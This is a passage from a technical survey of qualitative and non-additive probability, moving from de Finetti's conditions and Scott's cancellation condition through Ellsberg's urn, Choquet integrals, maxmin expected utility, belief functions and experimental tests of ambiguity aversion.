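### De Finetti's conditions

De Finetti's conditions on a likelihood ranking are:

- Ordering: the ranking is complete and transitive.
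- Bounds: the certain event is more likely than the impossible one, and no event is less likely than the impossible one.
- Quasi-additivity: suppose C is incompatible with both A and B. Then A is at least as likely as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or C".

Every probability meets the last condition, which the earlier judgements about an outage, a data leak and a false alarm violated. The condition lets an agent compare two overlapping events by ignoring the part they share. Together with the bounds, it also implies monotonicity, which means that enlarging an event never makes it less likely.

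A preference ranking by N/P can violate quasi-additivity even though N and P are both additive. In the test for equal probability, for example, A and B ranked equally, but "A or C" ranked above "B or C". Theorems about likelihood therefore don't carry over to preference.

De Finetti first derived numbers from such a ranking by assuming an unlimited supply of extra propositions that the agent considers equally likely. *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement* (Snow, 2005) describes how de Finetti returned to the subject in 1949, in a reply to the mathematician George Polya, who thought numbers should play little role in modelling belief. This time de Finetti left out the extra propositions and conjectured that his conditions were enough for a ranking of any finite set of events to fit an additive probability.

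### A counterexample with five states

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted the conjecture in 1959. To see how, suppose a monitoring system knows that exactly one of five faults has occurred, and makes these comparisons:

| Less likely | More likely |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 or 3 |
| 2 or 3 | 1 or 4 |
| 1 or 5 | 3 or 4 |
| 1, 3 or 4 | 2 or 5 |

Faults 1, 3 and 4 appear twice in each column, and faults 2 and 5 appear once in each, so the probabilities in either column add up to 2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅. If an additive probability fit all four rows, every entry on the left would be smaller than the one beside it, and the left column would have a smaller total. Because the totals are equal, no additive probability fits all four rows.

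Any three rows can be satisfied together. For example, weights of 21, 40, 50, 70 and 98 for the five faults (divided by their total, 279, to give probabilities) satisfy the first three but not the fourth, because "1, 3 or 4" has a total weight of 141 and "2 or 5" only 138.

A complete ranking of all 32 events can contain the four comparisons and still meet de Finetti's conditions. We can give faults 1 to 5 weights of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10 and rank events by total weight. The two events in each row then tie, at 7, 9, 12 and 14. The only other ties come from adding the same faults to both sides of a row. For example, "2 or 4" ties with "1, 2 or 3". We then break every tie in the direction of the row it comes from. The ranking stays transitive because no three events have the same weight. It meets quasi-additivity because we break a tie the same way whatever faults the two sides share.

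*A Counterexample to Fishburn’s Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability* (Conder and Slinko, 2004) uses this method to build larger examples and calls such rankings "almost representable". Here, probabilities of 1/14, 1/7, 5/28, 1/4 and 5/14 reverse none of the system's comparisons but turn nine of them into ties. An observer who needs only rough probabilities would lose little by using these. No smaller counterexample exists among rankings without ties, because de Finetti's conditions are sufficient when there are fewer than five states.

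Snow's analysis helps to explain what goes wrong. When faults 1 to 5 have weights 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10, four quantities equal 2: the weight of fault 1, the gap between faults 4 and 3, the gap between faults 2 and 1, and the gap between "3 or 4" and fault 5. In the table, the first row puts fault 1 above the gap between 4 and 3, the second puts that gap above the gap between 2 and 1, the fourth puts the gap between 2 and 1 above the gap between "3 or 4" and 5, and the third puts that last gap above fault 1, so the ranking of these quantities is circular. Snow therefore proposes that an agent should also have a transitive ranking of such gaps. This excludes the counterexample, and he adds an assumption about collections of events to cover other finite cases.

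### Scott's cancellation condition

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found sufficient conditions, which the logician Dana Scott put into their usual form in 1964. Two lists of events are balanced if every state belongs to as many events on the first list as on the second. Scott's cancellation condition requires that, for any two balanced lists A₁, …, Aₙ and B₁, …, Bₙ, if each A except the last is at least as likely as the corresponding B, then Bₙ is at least as likely as Aₙ.

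A complete ranking of finitely many events that respects de Finetti's bounds fits an additive probability exactly when it meets this condition for every n. In the example, the right-hand column is the first list and the left-hand column is the second. Given the first three rows, the condition requires "1, 3 or 4" to be at least as likely as "2 or 5", but the fourth row contradicts this.

Transitivity and quasi-additivity are special cases. The lists (A, B, C) and (B, C, A) are balanced, so if A is at least as likely as B, and B as C, A must be at least as likely as C. If C is incompatible with A and B, the lists (A, "B or C") and (B, "A or C") are balanced too. This gives one direction of quasi-additivity, and a similar pair of lists gives the other.

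Snow offers a betting argument for the condition. Suppose each event has a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and the monitoring system may choose one ticket from each row of the table. It takes the four on the right and expects them to do better than the four on the left. But the two sets always pay the same amount, $2 if the fault is 1, 3 or 4 and $1 if it is 2 or 5. The system sees an advantage where none is possible, although, unlike in a Dutch book, it isn't certain to lose money.

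This argument assumes that if an agent prefers each ticket to its counterpart, it should also prefer the whole set of tickets to the set of counterparts. An agent that cares about how tickets combine could reject this. For example, it might value a ticket more when it already holds one that pays in the opposite case. The argument works best for an agent that only wants as many of its chosen events as possible to happen, which is how Snow first describes the task.

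Snow doesn't think an agent who violates the condition must be irrational. Possibility theory, for example, ranks an event by its most plausible state. If fault 5 is the most plausible, "1 or 5" ties with "2 or 5" even if fault 2 is more plausible than fault 1, which violates quasi-additivity. If faults 1 to 5 have probabilities of 1/31, 2/31, 4/31, 8/31 and 16/31 respectively, the more probable of two events is always the one that contains the most plausible fault they don't share. Each ranking therefore determines the other, and Snow concludes that if one is reasonable, so is the other.

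He seems right that the two rankings contain the same information. But they lead to different choices, since an agent that bets by the possibility ranking is indifferent between "1 or 5" and "2 or 5". So additivity is easier to defend as a requirement on a particular use of beliefs than on every ranking of plausibility.

### Checking a finite ranking with a linear program

An observer can test a ranking without going through every pair of balanced lists. The comparisons are linear inequalities in the unknown probabilities of the states, so a linear program can look for a solution. It maximises a number t subject to these constraints:

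- p₁, …, pₙ are at least 0 and add up to 1
- P(A) − P(B) ≥ t whenever A ranks above B
- P(A) = P(B) whenever A and B tie

If the largest possible t is positive, the program has found probabilities that fit. If that maximum is zero or negative, or if no numbers meet the constraints, no probabilities fit. For the four comparisons in the table, adding the inequalities gives 0 ≥ 4t, so t can't be positive.

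Ibeling and colleagues connect this test to Scott's condition through a standard theorem on linear inequalities. Either a probability fits the comparisons, or some of the comparisons, repeated if necessary, form balanced lists that violate the condition. Such lists prove that no probability fits, and the agent has to change at least one of the comparisons in them before one can.

To check a complete ranking, we need only compare events that are next to each other in it. This takes 31 comparisons for five faults and more than a million for twenty. The same program can also check an incomplete set of judgements, which is usually all an observer has.

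Conder and Slinko measure the size of a conflict by the number of distinct comparisons it involves, each of which may be repeated. In a ranking without ties that meets de Finetti's conditions, two or three comparisons can never conflict. For five states, it is enough to check every set of four. Peter Fishburn had conjectured that checking sets of n − 1 comparisons would be enough for n states. Conder and Slinko confirm this for six states but disprove it for seven by constructing a ranking in which any six comparisons are consistent but a particular set of seven isn't. An earlier result shows that it is never necessary to check sets of more than n + 1. The smallest conflicts get larger as the number of states grows, and Ibeling and colleagues prove that no finite list of general conditions like de Finetti's can be sufficient for every finite case.

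The linear program can also become very large. If the judgements concern sentences built from basic claims with "and", "or" and "not", the number of states grows exponentially with the number of claims. Deciding whether any probability fits such judgements is NP-complete, so it is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true.

The other limit is that conditional judgements can lead to nonlinear equations. Suppose an agent thinks "A and B" is as likely as not, and A given B is as likely as B. Then P(A and B) = P(B)² = 1/2, so P(B) must be 1/√2. Unconditional comparisons between finitely many events never force an irrational probability. Ibeling and colleagues show that problems with conditional comparisons belong to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

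### Fine divisions and unique probabilities

A finite ranking that passes the test usually fits many probabilities. If an agent's only judgment is that A is more likely than not-A, then P(A) could be any number between 1/2 and 1.

Savage removed this freedom by assuming that whenever A is more likely than B, the certain event can be divided into finitely many parts, each so small that adding it to B still leaves B less likely than A. This assumption and de Finetti's conditions together imply that the certain event can be split into any number of equally likely parts.

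If A is more likely than five of sixteen equally likely parts combined, and less likely than six, its probability lies between 0.3125 and 0.375. With 1,024 parts, the range is less than 0.001 wide. The range keeps shrinking toward zero width as the number of parts grows, so only one number fits every such comparison.

Fine divisions also show what is wrong with the five-fault ranking. Suppose the monitoring system considers a spinner unrelated to the faults, whose quarters split each fault into four equally likely parts. The first row of the table must then hold within the first quarter, the second row within the second quarter, and so on. By quasi-additivity, the union of the four less likely events is less likely than the union of the other four. But each union contains two quarters of each of faults 1, 3 and 4, and one quarter of each of faults 2 and 5, so the unions must be equally likely.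 The system therefore can't extend its ranking to the spinner without breaking de Finetti's conditions.

Snow thinks de Finetti would have been reluctant to rely on such devices. De Finetti knew in 1949 that extra propositions could rescue his conjecture, but didn't pursue the idea, perhaps because he wanted a theory of belief that didn't depend on gambling equipment. A more practical problem for an observer is that the agent may have no opinions about the spinner.

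C. Villegas reached a similar result in 1964 with different assumptions. His algebra contains the "or" of any infinite sequence of its events. The ranking has no atoms, meaning that any event more likely than the impossible one has a part that is less likely than the event itself but still more likely than the impossible one. He also assumes continuity: if every event in a narrowing sequence is at least as likely as A, so is the limit, and likewise for "at most as likely".

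*Subjective inference* (Mackenzie, 2025) restates the theorem as an equivalence. A ranking that meets de Finetti's conditions is continuous and has no atoms if and only if it fits a countably additive, atomless probability. No other probability then fits the ranking. Countable additivity means that probabilities also add up over infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events. Savage's conditions guarantee additivity only for finitely many events at a time.

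Both theorems exclude a ranking that uses one atomless probability first and a second one only to break ties. If A and B are equally likely under the first probability and A is more likely under the second, A ranks above B. But adding to B any part with positive first probability, however small, moves it above A, which violates Savage's assumption. It also violates Villegas's continuity, because the enlarged B stays above A as the added part shrinks to nothing, while B alone ranks below A.

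### When a larger event can rank lower

Mackenzie keeps ordering, quasi-additivity, continuity and the absence of atoms, but drops monotonicity. He has in mind an agent that has seen a clue and ranks events by how much the clue raises or lowers their probability. Capacities, including belief functions, instead keep monotonicity and drop additivity.

In his example, a detective finds a shoeprint that incriminates the butler and exonerates the maid. Suppose the detective's probabilities change like this:

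| Culprit | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Maid | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Gardener | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The maid's guilt ranks below the impossible event, whose probability stays at 0. "The butler or the maid" has a change of 0, so it ranks below "the butler" even though it includes that event. Because some changes are negative, they form a signed measure instead of a probability.

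Mackenzie proves that any ranking that meets his conditions comes from a signed measure, unless it ranks all events equally. The measure is unique when scaled so that its largest absolute value is 1. His proof splits the certain event into two parts, one in which no event has a negative value and one in which none has a positive value. He applies Villegas's theorem to each part, then puts the two resulting measures on a common scale by finding events that cancel each other out.

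An observer could get such a ranking from an agent's bets. If market prices equal the agent's old probabilities and the agent cares only about expected profit, it will rank bets by how much its probabilities have risen above those prices. The ranking shows the direction of the change but not its size.

If the certain event ties with the impossible one, the observer can always represent the ranking as a change of belief caused by learning that some event in the algebra is true. The new probabilities are then unique, but they can be wrong. Mackenzie imagines an agent who gives an archery champion's arrow a 77% chance of hitting the bullseye, then sees that the champion is drunk and lowers the chance to 25%. If no bet on the champion's sobriety is available, a fall of 77 percentage points would produce the same ranking as the actual fall of 52. An observer who sees only the ranking could therefore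 suppose that the agent has learned that the arrow missed, and infer a new probability of zero.

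## What can replace additive probability, and how does it guide choice?

Whereas Mackenzie's detective gives up monotonicity, economists who study ambiguity (uncertainty without known probabilities) give up additivity, mostly because of a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball, and each ticket pays as follows:

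| Ticket | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $10 | $10 |

People commonly choose the red ticket over the black one, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Both times they take the ticket whose chance of winning they know (1/3 and 2/3). Ellsberg didn't run the experiment himself, but Siniscalchi's *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* reports that later experimenters found similar behaviour.

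No additive probability fits these choices. If the agent bets on whichever event it thinks likelier, the first choice implies P(red) > P(black). The second implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red). Like the judgements about an outage, a leak and a false alarm, these choices violate de Finetti's quasi-additivity. They also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires that the choice between two acts not depend on states where they pay the same. The red and black tickets both pay nothing on yellow. Changing that payment to $10 for both turns them into the other two tickets, and the agent's preference reverses.

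Jeffrey's theory can produce Ellsberg's pattern with an ordinary probability, because it treats holding a ticket as a proposition, which can be evidence about the urn. Suppose an agent suspects that the organiser fills the urn to save prize money. It might give black a probability of 1/4 if it holds the black ticket, and yellow a probability of 1/4 if it holds the red-or-yellow ticket. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, the four tickets in the table have desirabilities of 3.33, 2.5, 5.83 and 6.67, which fit Ellsberg's pattern. This explanation is weaker if the agent can choose which of the unknown colours to bet on, because it would then have to believe that its own choice is unlucky.

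### Capacities and the Choquet integral

For an agent without such suspicions, this capacity fits both choices:

| Event | Capacity v |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | 1/6 |
| Yellow | 1/6 |
| Red or black | 1/2 |
| Red or yellow | 1/2 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

The certain event has the value 1. Additivity holds for "red or black", since 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, but fails for "black or yellow", whose value is more than the 1/3 its parts add up to. The values of an event and its complement can also add up to less than 1. For example, the values of black and "red or yellow" add up to 2/3.

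With a capacity, multiplying each payoff by the value of its event gives odd results. A ticket that pays $10 whatever the colour would be worth 10 × (1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6), or $6.67. The Choquet integral avoids this by working with improvements in payoff. Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ be events of which exactly one happens, with utilities u₁ > u₂ > u₃. The value of the bet is then

(u₁ − u₂) · v(E₁) + (u₂ − u₃) · v(E₁ or E₂) + u₃

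The agent is sure of at least u₃. It adds to u₃ each further improvement, multiplied by the capacity of the event that the outcome is at least that good.

A bet that pays 12 on black, 6 on red and 0 on yellow, again with utility equal to money, has a value of 6 × 1/6 + 6 × 1/2 + 0 = 4. Rearranging the sum gives 12 × 1/6 + 6 × 1/3 + 0 × 1/2, so black has weight 1/6, red 1/3 and yellow 1/2. If we swap the payoffs on black and yellow, the bet is still worth 4, but black now has weight 1/2 and yellow 1/6. The weights add up to 1 within each bet, but a colour's weight depends on how its payoff ranks among the others. Disappointment aversion has a similar effect, though there the agent starts with an additive probability.

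### What Schmeidler weakened

Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, derived this way of choosing from conditions on preferences. In his framework, an act assigns each state a lottery with stated chances, which lets him mix acts. Standard theory then extends the independence condition from lotteries to these acts.

Ellsberg's choices violate this condition. With the capacity above, the red ticket is worth 3.33 and the black one 1.67, but mixing each half and half with a yellow ticket reverses their order. The red mixture has utility 5 on red and on yellow, so it is worth 5 × 1/2 = 2.5. The black mixture has utility 5 on black and on yellow, so it is worth 5 × 2/3 = 3.33. The black mixture is worth more because black and yellow tickets hedge each other, so its value doesn't depend on the unknown proportion.

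Schmeidler therefore requires independence only for acts that can't hedge each other. Two acts are comonotonic if there is no pair of states where the first act does better in one state than in the other and the second act does the reverse. The black and yellow tickets aren't comonotonic, since one does better on black and the other on yellow. Schmeidler's axiom, comonotonic independence, applies only when all three acts in the comparison are comonotonic with one another. Together with ordering, continuity and monotonicity, it implies that there is a unique capacity and a utility function such that the agent ranks acts by their Choquet integrals.

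These conditions allow an agent to like ambiguity as well as dislike it. Schmeidler calls an agent uncertainty averse if, whenever f is at least as good as g, any mixture of the two is also at least as good as g. As Siniscalchi explains, this holds exactly when the capacity is convex, meaning that for all events E and F,

v(E or F) + v(E and F) ≥ v(E) + v(F)

The urn's capacity is convex. Mixing the bet worth 4 equally with its counterpart, which swaps black and yellow, shows the effect of this convexity, because the mixture has utility 6 whatever colour is drawn.

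The theory doesn't require lotteries with known probabilities. Gilboa derived a non-additive version in Savage's setting, which has no such lotteries. Chew and Wakker weakened the sure-thing principle by requiring it only for comonotonic acts, which never rank two states in opposite orders.

### The worst case over a credal set

An agent might instead refuse to settle on one probability and consider a whole set of them. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, have such an agent value an act f by its lowest expected utility over a credal set C:

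V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility of f under P

For the urn, let C contain every probability that gives red 1/3 and black something between 1/6 and 1/2. Yellow gets the rest, so it has the same range. These are the worst cases:

| Ticket | Least favourable probability in C | Worst expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Any (red is always 1/3) | 3.33 |
| Black | Black 1/6, yellow 1/2 | 1.67 |
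| Red or yellow | Yellow 1/6, black 1/2 | 5 |
| Black or yellow | Any (together always 2/3) | 6.67 |

The capacity gives the same four values. It also matches the worst-case value of the three-payoff bet, which occurs when black has probability 1/6 and is 12 × 1/6 + 6 × 1/3 = 4.

The agreement follows from convexity. For any convex capacity, the Choquet integral equals the worst expected utility over all the probabilities that give each event at least its capacity. Here red must have probability at least 1/3 and "black or yellow" at least 2/3, so red has exactly 1/3. The converse fails because some agents who follow the worst-case rule violate comonotonic independence.

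Gilboa and Schmeidler replace that condition with certainty-independence, which requires that mixing two acts with the same constant act (one that gives the same lottery in every state) not change their order. Mixing with a constant act provides no hedge, so this requirement seems reasonable even for someone who dislikes ambiguity. Their other main condition is uncertainty aversion. They prove that the agent's preferences then determine the credal set uniquely, unless the agent is indifferent between all acts.

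This uniqueness depends on assuming the worst-case rule. Siniscalchi describes a generalisation in which the agent gives weight α to the worst expected utility and 1 − α to the best. In an example from *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), an agent considers every division of the 60 unknown balls possible and uses α = 3/4. Its black ticket has a worst value of 0 and a best value of 6.67, so the agent values it at 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 6.67 = 1.67. This agent ranks all bets exactly as the agent with the narrower set and α = 1 does. So an observer who sees only choices can't separate how much an agent thinks it doesn't know from how cautious it is, much as a Bolker ranking doesn't determine the division between P and N.

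Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues object that the worst-case rule is too restrictive about which belief the agent uses for each prospect. In Truman Bewley's alternative, which doesn't select a belief, the agent prefers f to g only if f has the higher expected utility under every probability in the set. The agent then can't rank a bet on red against a bet on black, because black could be more or less likely than red. Bewley's theory preserves independence but gives up completeness, and it permits Ellsberg's choices without predicting them.

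### Belief functions

Some capacities have a simple interpretation as evidence. Imagine dividing one unit of belief among sets of possibilities. Each share is called a mass, and a share that supports "black or yellow" without favouring either colour stays with the pair. The belief in an event A is then the sum of all the masses on A and on the sets inside it:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all B contained in A

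Masses of 1/3 on red, 1/6 on black, 1/6 on yellow and 1/3 on "black or yellow" reproduce the urn's capacity. "Black or yellow" gets 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3. An additive probability is the special case in which every mass is on a single possibility.

Wong, Yao and Lingras (1991), in *Compatibility of Quantitative and Qualitative Representations of Belief*, give the conditions under which a likelihood ranking of finitely many events fits a belief function:

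- Ordering: the ranking is complete and transitive, and the certain event ranks above the impossible one.
- Dominance: no event ranks above an event that contains it.
- Partial monotonicity: suppose A contains B, and C is incompatible with A. If A ranks above B, then "A or C" ranks above "B or C".

These conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. Partial monotonicity is much weaker than quasi-additivity because it only concerns nested events. Ellsberg's preferences satisfy it because neither red nor black contains the other. Every ranking that meets de Finetti's conditions also satisfies it, so a belief function can represent the five-fault ranking that refuted his conjecture, although no probability can. The possibility ranking violates it. Fault 2 ranks above the impossible event, so partial monotonicity requires "2 or 5" to rank above "5" alone, but the two tie if fault 5 is the most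 plausible.

The proof assigns the numbers from the bottom of the ranking up, starting with 0 for the impossible event. Each higher level gets at least 1 more than the level below, and more if needed to keep every mass nonnegative. Dividing every number by the certain event's number then gives the certain event a value of 1.

Many different numbers can represent the same ranking. Wong and colleagues give the example of two possibilities, the second likelier than the first. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 fit this ranking, but so do beliefs of 0.2 and 0.5, and values of 0.6 and 0.7, which are neither probabilities nor beliefs. So finding that a belief function fits a ranking is not evidence against an additive probability.

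Engineers have built belief functions into neural networks. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) trains image classifiers to output beliefs about sets of classes. With ten classes there are 1,013 sets of two or more, so the network uses only some of them. A version for language models predicts a belief function over possible next tokens (words or parts of words), then converts it into an ordinary, additive probability distribution to choose one.

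### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to describe how people judge probabilities. Its numbers belong to descriptions of events, called hypotheses. Someone comparing hypothesis A with hypothesis B judges the probability of A to be

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support, or strength of evidence, that each description brings to mind.

Suppose an engineer asks whether an outage came from an attack or an ordinary fault. If "an attack" has support 4 and "an ordinary fault" has 6, the judged probability of an attack is 4/10 = 0.4. If the first hypothesis is unpacked into "a stolen password, a malicious update or some other attack", the longer description reminds the engineer of ways an attack could happen, so its support might rise to 6 and the probability to 6/12 = 0.5. Assessed separately, the three parts might have supports of 3, 2 and 2, which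 total 7. Under the theory, unpacking can't lower support, and the supports of the separate parts add up to at least that of the unpacked hypothesis.

This quotient differs from Bolker's because support isn't additive over incompatible events, while his numerator and denominator both are. Two opposing hypotheses still get probabilities that add up to 1 (0.4 and 0.6 at first), so a check that uses only one hypothesis and its negation can miss the failure of additivity.

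No capacity can represent these judgements either, because a capacity gives each event one value, and the engineer gives different probabilities to "an attack" and its unpacked description, which are the same proposition. Support theory doesn't include a rule for choice. If the engineer used its numbers as prices, they would sell for $4 a ticket that pays $10 if there is an attack, then buy it back for $5 under the longer description, losing $1.

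### A quotient for ambiguity

David Ahn's *Ambiguity without a state space* (2008) has agents rank sets of lotteries. An agent that gets a set knows that it faces one of the lotteries in it, but not which one. To value a set A, the agent transforms the expected utility u of each lottery with a function φ and averages the results using a second-order measure μ, a measure on the lotteries themselves:

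V(A) = (the integral of φ(u) over A with respect to μ) / μ(A)

The numerator and denominator of this fraction are both additive over disjoint sets. The fraction is therefore a quotient of measures, and the union of two disjoint sets ranks between them, as in Bolker's averaging condition.

In this scheme, Ellsberg's red ticket is a single lottery with a 1/3 chance of winning, and the black ticket is the set of lotteries with chances from 0 to 2/3. Suppose μ weights all chances equally, winning has utility 1, and φ is the square root. The red ticket is then worth √(1/3), about 0.577, while the black ticket averages about 0.544. "Black or yellow" is worth √(2/3), about 0.816, while "red or yellow" has chances from 1/3 to 1 and averages about 0.808. These values produce both of Ellsberg's choices, although each part of the quotient is additive.

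A concave φ, one that flattens as utility rises, can represent dislike of ambiguity. So can a μ that gives more weight to poor lotteries, and with such a μ even φ(u) = u produces both choices. Bolker's freedom applies here too. Adding −0.5 times the numerator to μ gives a lottery with winning chance p the weight 1 − 0.5√p and turns φ into √p/(1 − 0.5√p), which leaves the ranking of sets unchanged. But the new φ is no longer concave at high chances, so the shape of φ alone doesn't measure an agent's attitude to ambiguity.

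Another theory, by Yang, uses the more general representation that remains when impartiality is dropped. It gives the agent an additive probability for some events and a utility for sets of outcomes. For the black ticket, the agent considers "nothing" if the ball is red and "$0 or $10" if it isn't. The utility of each set depends on a balancing value, and the agent ranks an act by the balancing value at which its expected utility is zero. Bolker similarly ranks propositions by where the function J crosses zero, and Yang's agents likewise satisfy betweenness for ordinary risks.

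### Sure losses and changes of plan

The oldest complaint about non-additive beliefs is that they lead to sure losses. Suppose an agent uses the urn's capacity to set a single price for buying or selling each ticket. It sells a black ticket and a yellow ticket for $1.67 each, and buys a black-or-yellow ticket for $6.67. The payouts cancel whatever colour is drawn, so the agent loses $3.33.

An agent that follows the worst-case rule wouldn't make these trades. When it sells a black ticket, the worst case is that black has probability 1/2, so it asks for at least $5. It buys at $1.67 or less, sells at $5 or more, and does neither in between. No other series of trades can cause it a sure loss either, as long as its credal set stays the same. Each trade it accepts must leave the worst-case value of everything it holds at least as high as before, and a sure loss would lower that value.

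The worst-case agent can still miss a sure gain. Suppose someone offers it a black ticket for $3 and, after it refuses, a red-or-yellow ticket for $6. The worst-case values are $1.67 and $5, so it refuses both, though the two together cost $9 and always pay $10. An agent with a single probability would buy at least one, since the two expected payouts add up to $10. The worst-case agent would buy both if it saw the offers together, so this problem matters most when it doesn't know what offers will follow.

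New information can also lead the agent to a sure loss. Suppose the agent holds the red-or-yellow ticket and pays $1 to exchange it for the black-or-yellow one, which raises its worst-case expected payoff from $5 to $6.67. It then learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both tickets pay $10 and the agent has wasted its dollar. If it isn't, the agent updates every probability distribution in its credal set. Red now has a probability between 0.4 and 0.67, and black has one between 0.33 and 0.6. The worst-case expected payoffs are now $4 for red and $3.33 for black, so the agent pays another 50 cents to change back. It ends up with its original ticket and $1.50 less, so it loses money whether or not the ball is yellow.

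A different way of updating wouldn't solve the problem. Gilboa and Schmeidler later studied a rule that keeps only the probabilities that made the observed event most likely. Here, that rule leaves red at 0.4 and black at 0.6, so the agent still prefers the black-or-yellow ticket. But an agent that had preferred the plain red ticket to the black one would now switch to black. Once yellow is ruled out, Ellsberg's two choices become the same choice between red and black, so any strict preference will contradict one of the agent's earlier ones.

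The agent could avoid the contradiction by letting its preference depend on what the tickets would have paid on yellow. It could then keep both plans, but it would treat two identical prospects differently because of an outcome that can no longer happen.

Foresight also prevents the loss, because an agent that expects to change back won't pay for the first exchange. But it then has a reason to avoid free information. If nobody tells it about yellow, it can keep a ticket worth $6.67, whereas if it hears the news it will end up with a plan worth $5, so it should be willing to pay up to $1.67 not to be told.

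Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider remove the reversal by requiring plans to be consistent for a fixed order in which information arrives. Siniscalchi notes that this restricts the possible credal sets. In the urn, the set must combine every probability of yellow from 1/6 to 1/2 with every probability of red given "not yellow" from 0.4 to 0.67. The set then includes probabilities of red from 0.2 to 0.56, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. The worst-case expected payoff for "black or yellow" drops to $4.44 while that for "red or yellow" stays at $5, so the agent no longer makes the second Ellsberg choice, which the theory was meant to explain.

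In *Second-Order Representations*, Evren (2024) gives the agent one additive belief about which distribution over states is true, and the agent updates it by Bayes' rule. Choices can determine this belief uniquely, and a separate part of the model represents the agent's dislike of ambiguity. This makes learning more orderly, but the agent can't keep both of Ellsberg's choices after the news about yellow unless payoffs on yellow still affect its decisions.

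### Testing the theories on people

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues test these theories with data from an experiment that Ahn and others published in 2014, in which 154 people each made 50 choices. Each time, they divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in a different state. The assets' prices varied between choices. One of the three states had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion, as in Ellsberg's urn. For comparison, Dembo and colleagues use an experiment in which 168 people knew that all three states had probability 1/3.

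They score how closely each person's choices fit a theory by shrinking the budgets until no contradiction remains. A score of 0.9 means that the person wasted up to 10% of each budget by the theory's standards. Nobody fitted expected utility perfectly, and only 20 people fitted any consistent ranking at all. These are the shares of people who scored above 0.9:

| Theory | Share above 0.9 |
|---|---|
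| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 28.6% |
| A weighted average of the worst and best cases | 39.6% |
| Any sensible rule based on equal probabilities | 44.8% |
| The better of the previous two for each person | 50.0% |
| Any sensible rule that treats the two unknown states alike | 68.2% |

"Sensible" here means that the person never chooses a worse distribution of payoffs, judged by the probabilities that the rule recognises. The last row covers both the worst-case rule and its main rivals, so it sets an upper limit on how well they can do but doesn't confirm any of them.

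A broader theory always fits at least as well as a narrower one it contains, so the higher figures could merely reflect the broader theory's flexibility. Dembo and colleagues therefore simulated subjects whose random choices fit equal probabilities about as well as the real subjects' choices did. Allowing several probabilities improved the fit more for the real subjects than for the simulated ones, which suggests that at least some real subjects disliked ambiguity. One subject, who bought nearly equal amounts of the two uncertain assets almost every time, scored 0.66 for expected utility and 0.85 for the weighted average of worst and best cases.

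The dislike was mild on average, however. If the agent considers every division of the unknown probability possible, α = 1/2 gives ordinary expected utility. The best-fitting α was slightly above 1/2 for the typical person and below 0.65 for nearly everyone. The capacity that gives black 1/6 corresponds to α = 3/4, which implies more caution than almost all of these subjects showed. Expected utility also fitted about as well with unknown probabilities as with known ones. The weighted average was the better fit for 42.9% of subjects and equal probabilities for 44.8%. The evidence therefore supports moderate departures from additivity in some people.

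Experimenters often pay subjects for one randomly chosen decision, which can hide ambiguity aversion. Someone who bets on black in one round and yellow in another can use the random choice as a hedge. Dembo and colleagues cite an experiment in which this payment method roughly halved the measured aversion, but they argue that hedging was difficult across 50 varied budgets whose prices the subjects didn't know in advance.

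*An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues, 2026) provides more data for such tests. It contains 4,486 decisions about urns, some of which had an unknown total number of balls as well as unknown colours. Participants stated how much they would stake on a draw, but larger stakes improved their chances of taking part, so the amounts are only a rough guide to what each bet was worth to them.

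## Does a representation show what an agent believes?

Economists turned to capacities and credal sets because some people's choices fit no additive probability. Even when an additive probability does fit an agent's choices, non-additive numbers can fit them too. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Zynda (2000) uses this to question what a representation theorem can tell us about an agent's beliefs.

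### One bet on two scales

Suppose an agent ranks acts by expected utility with a probability p. Zynda replaces p with

b(A) = 9p(A) + 1

The impossible event now has the value 1 and the certain event has 10. If A and B are incompatible, then

b(A or B) = b(A) + b(B) − 1

so b isn't additive.

Suppose the release system gives an attack a probability of 0.3. It can choose either a bet with utility 10 if there is an attack and −2 if there isn't, or a sure utility of 2. The bet has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, so the system chooses the sure utility of 2.

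On the new scale, an attack has the value 3.7 and no attack has 7.3. If the system multiplied and added as before, the bet would be worth 37 − 14.6 = 22.4 and the sure thing 10 × 2 = 20, so it would take the bet. The old rule also doesn't give the sure thing a definite value, because the sure thing would be worth 22 if it were described as "2 if there is an attack, 2 if there isn't".

Both problems disappear if the system subtracts each utility once from its product:

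b(E₁) · u₁ − u₁ + b(E₂) · u₂ − u₂ + …

The bet is then worth 27 − 12.6 = 14.4, and the sure thing is worth 18 however we describe it. Since b − 1 equals 9p, the new rule always gives nine times the expected utility, so it ranks all acts as before.

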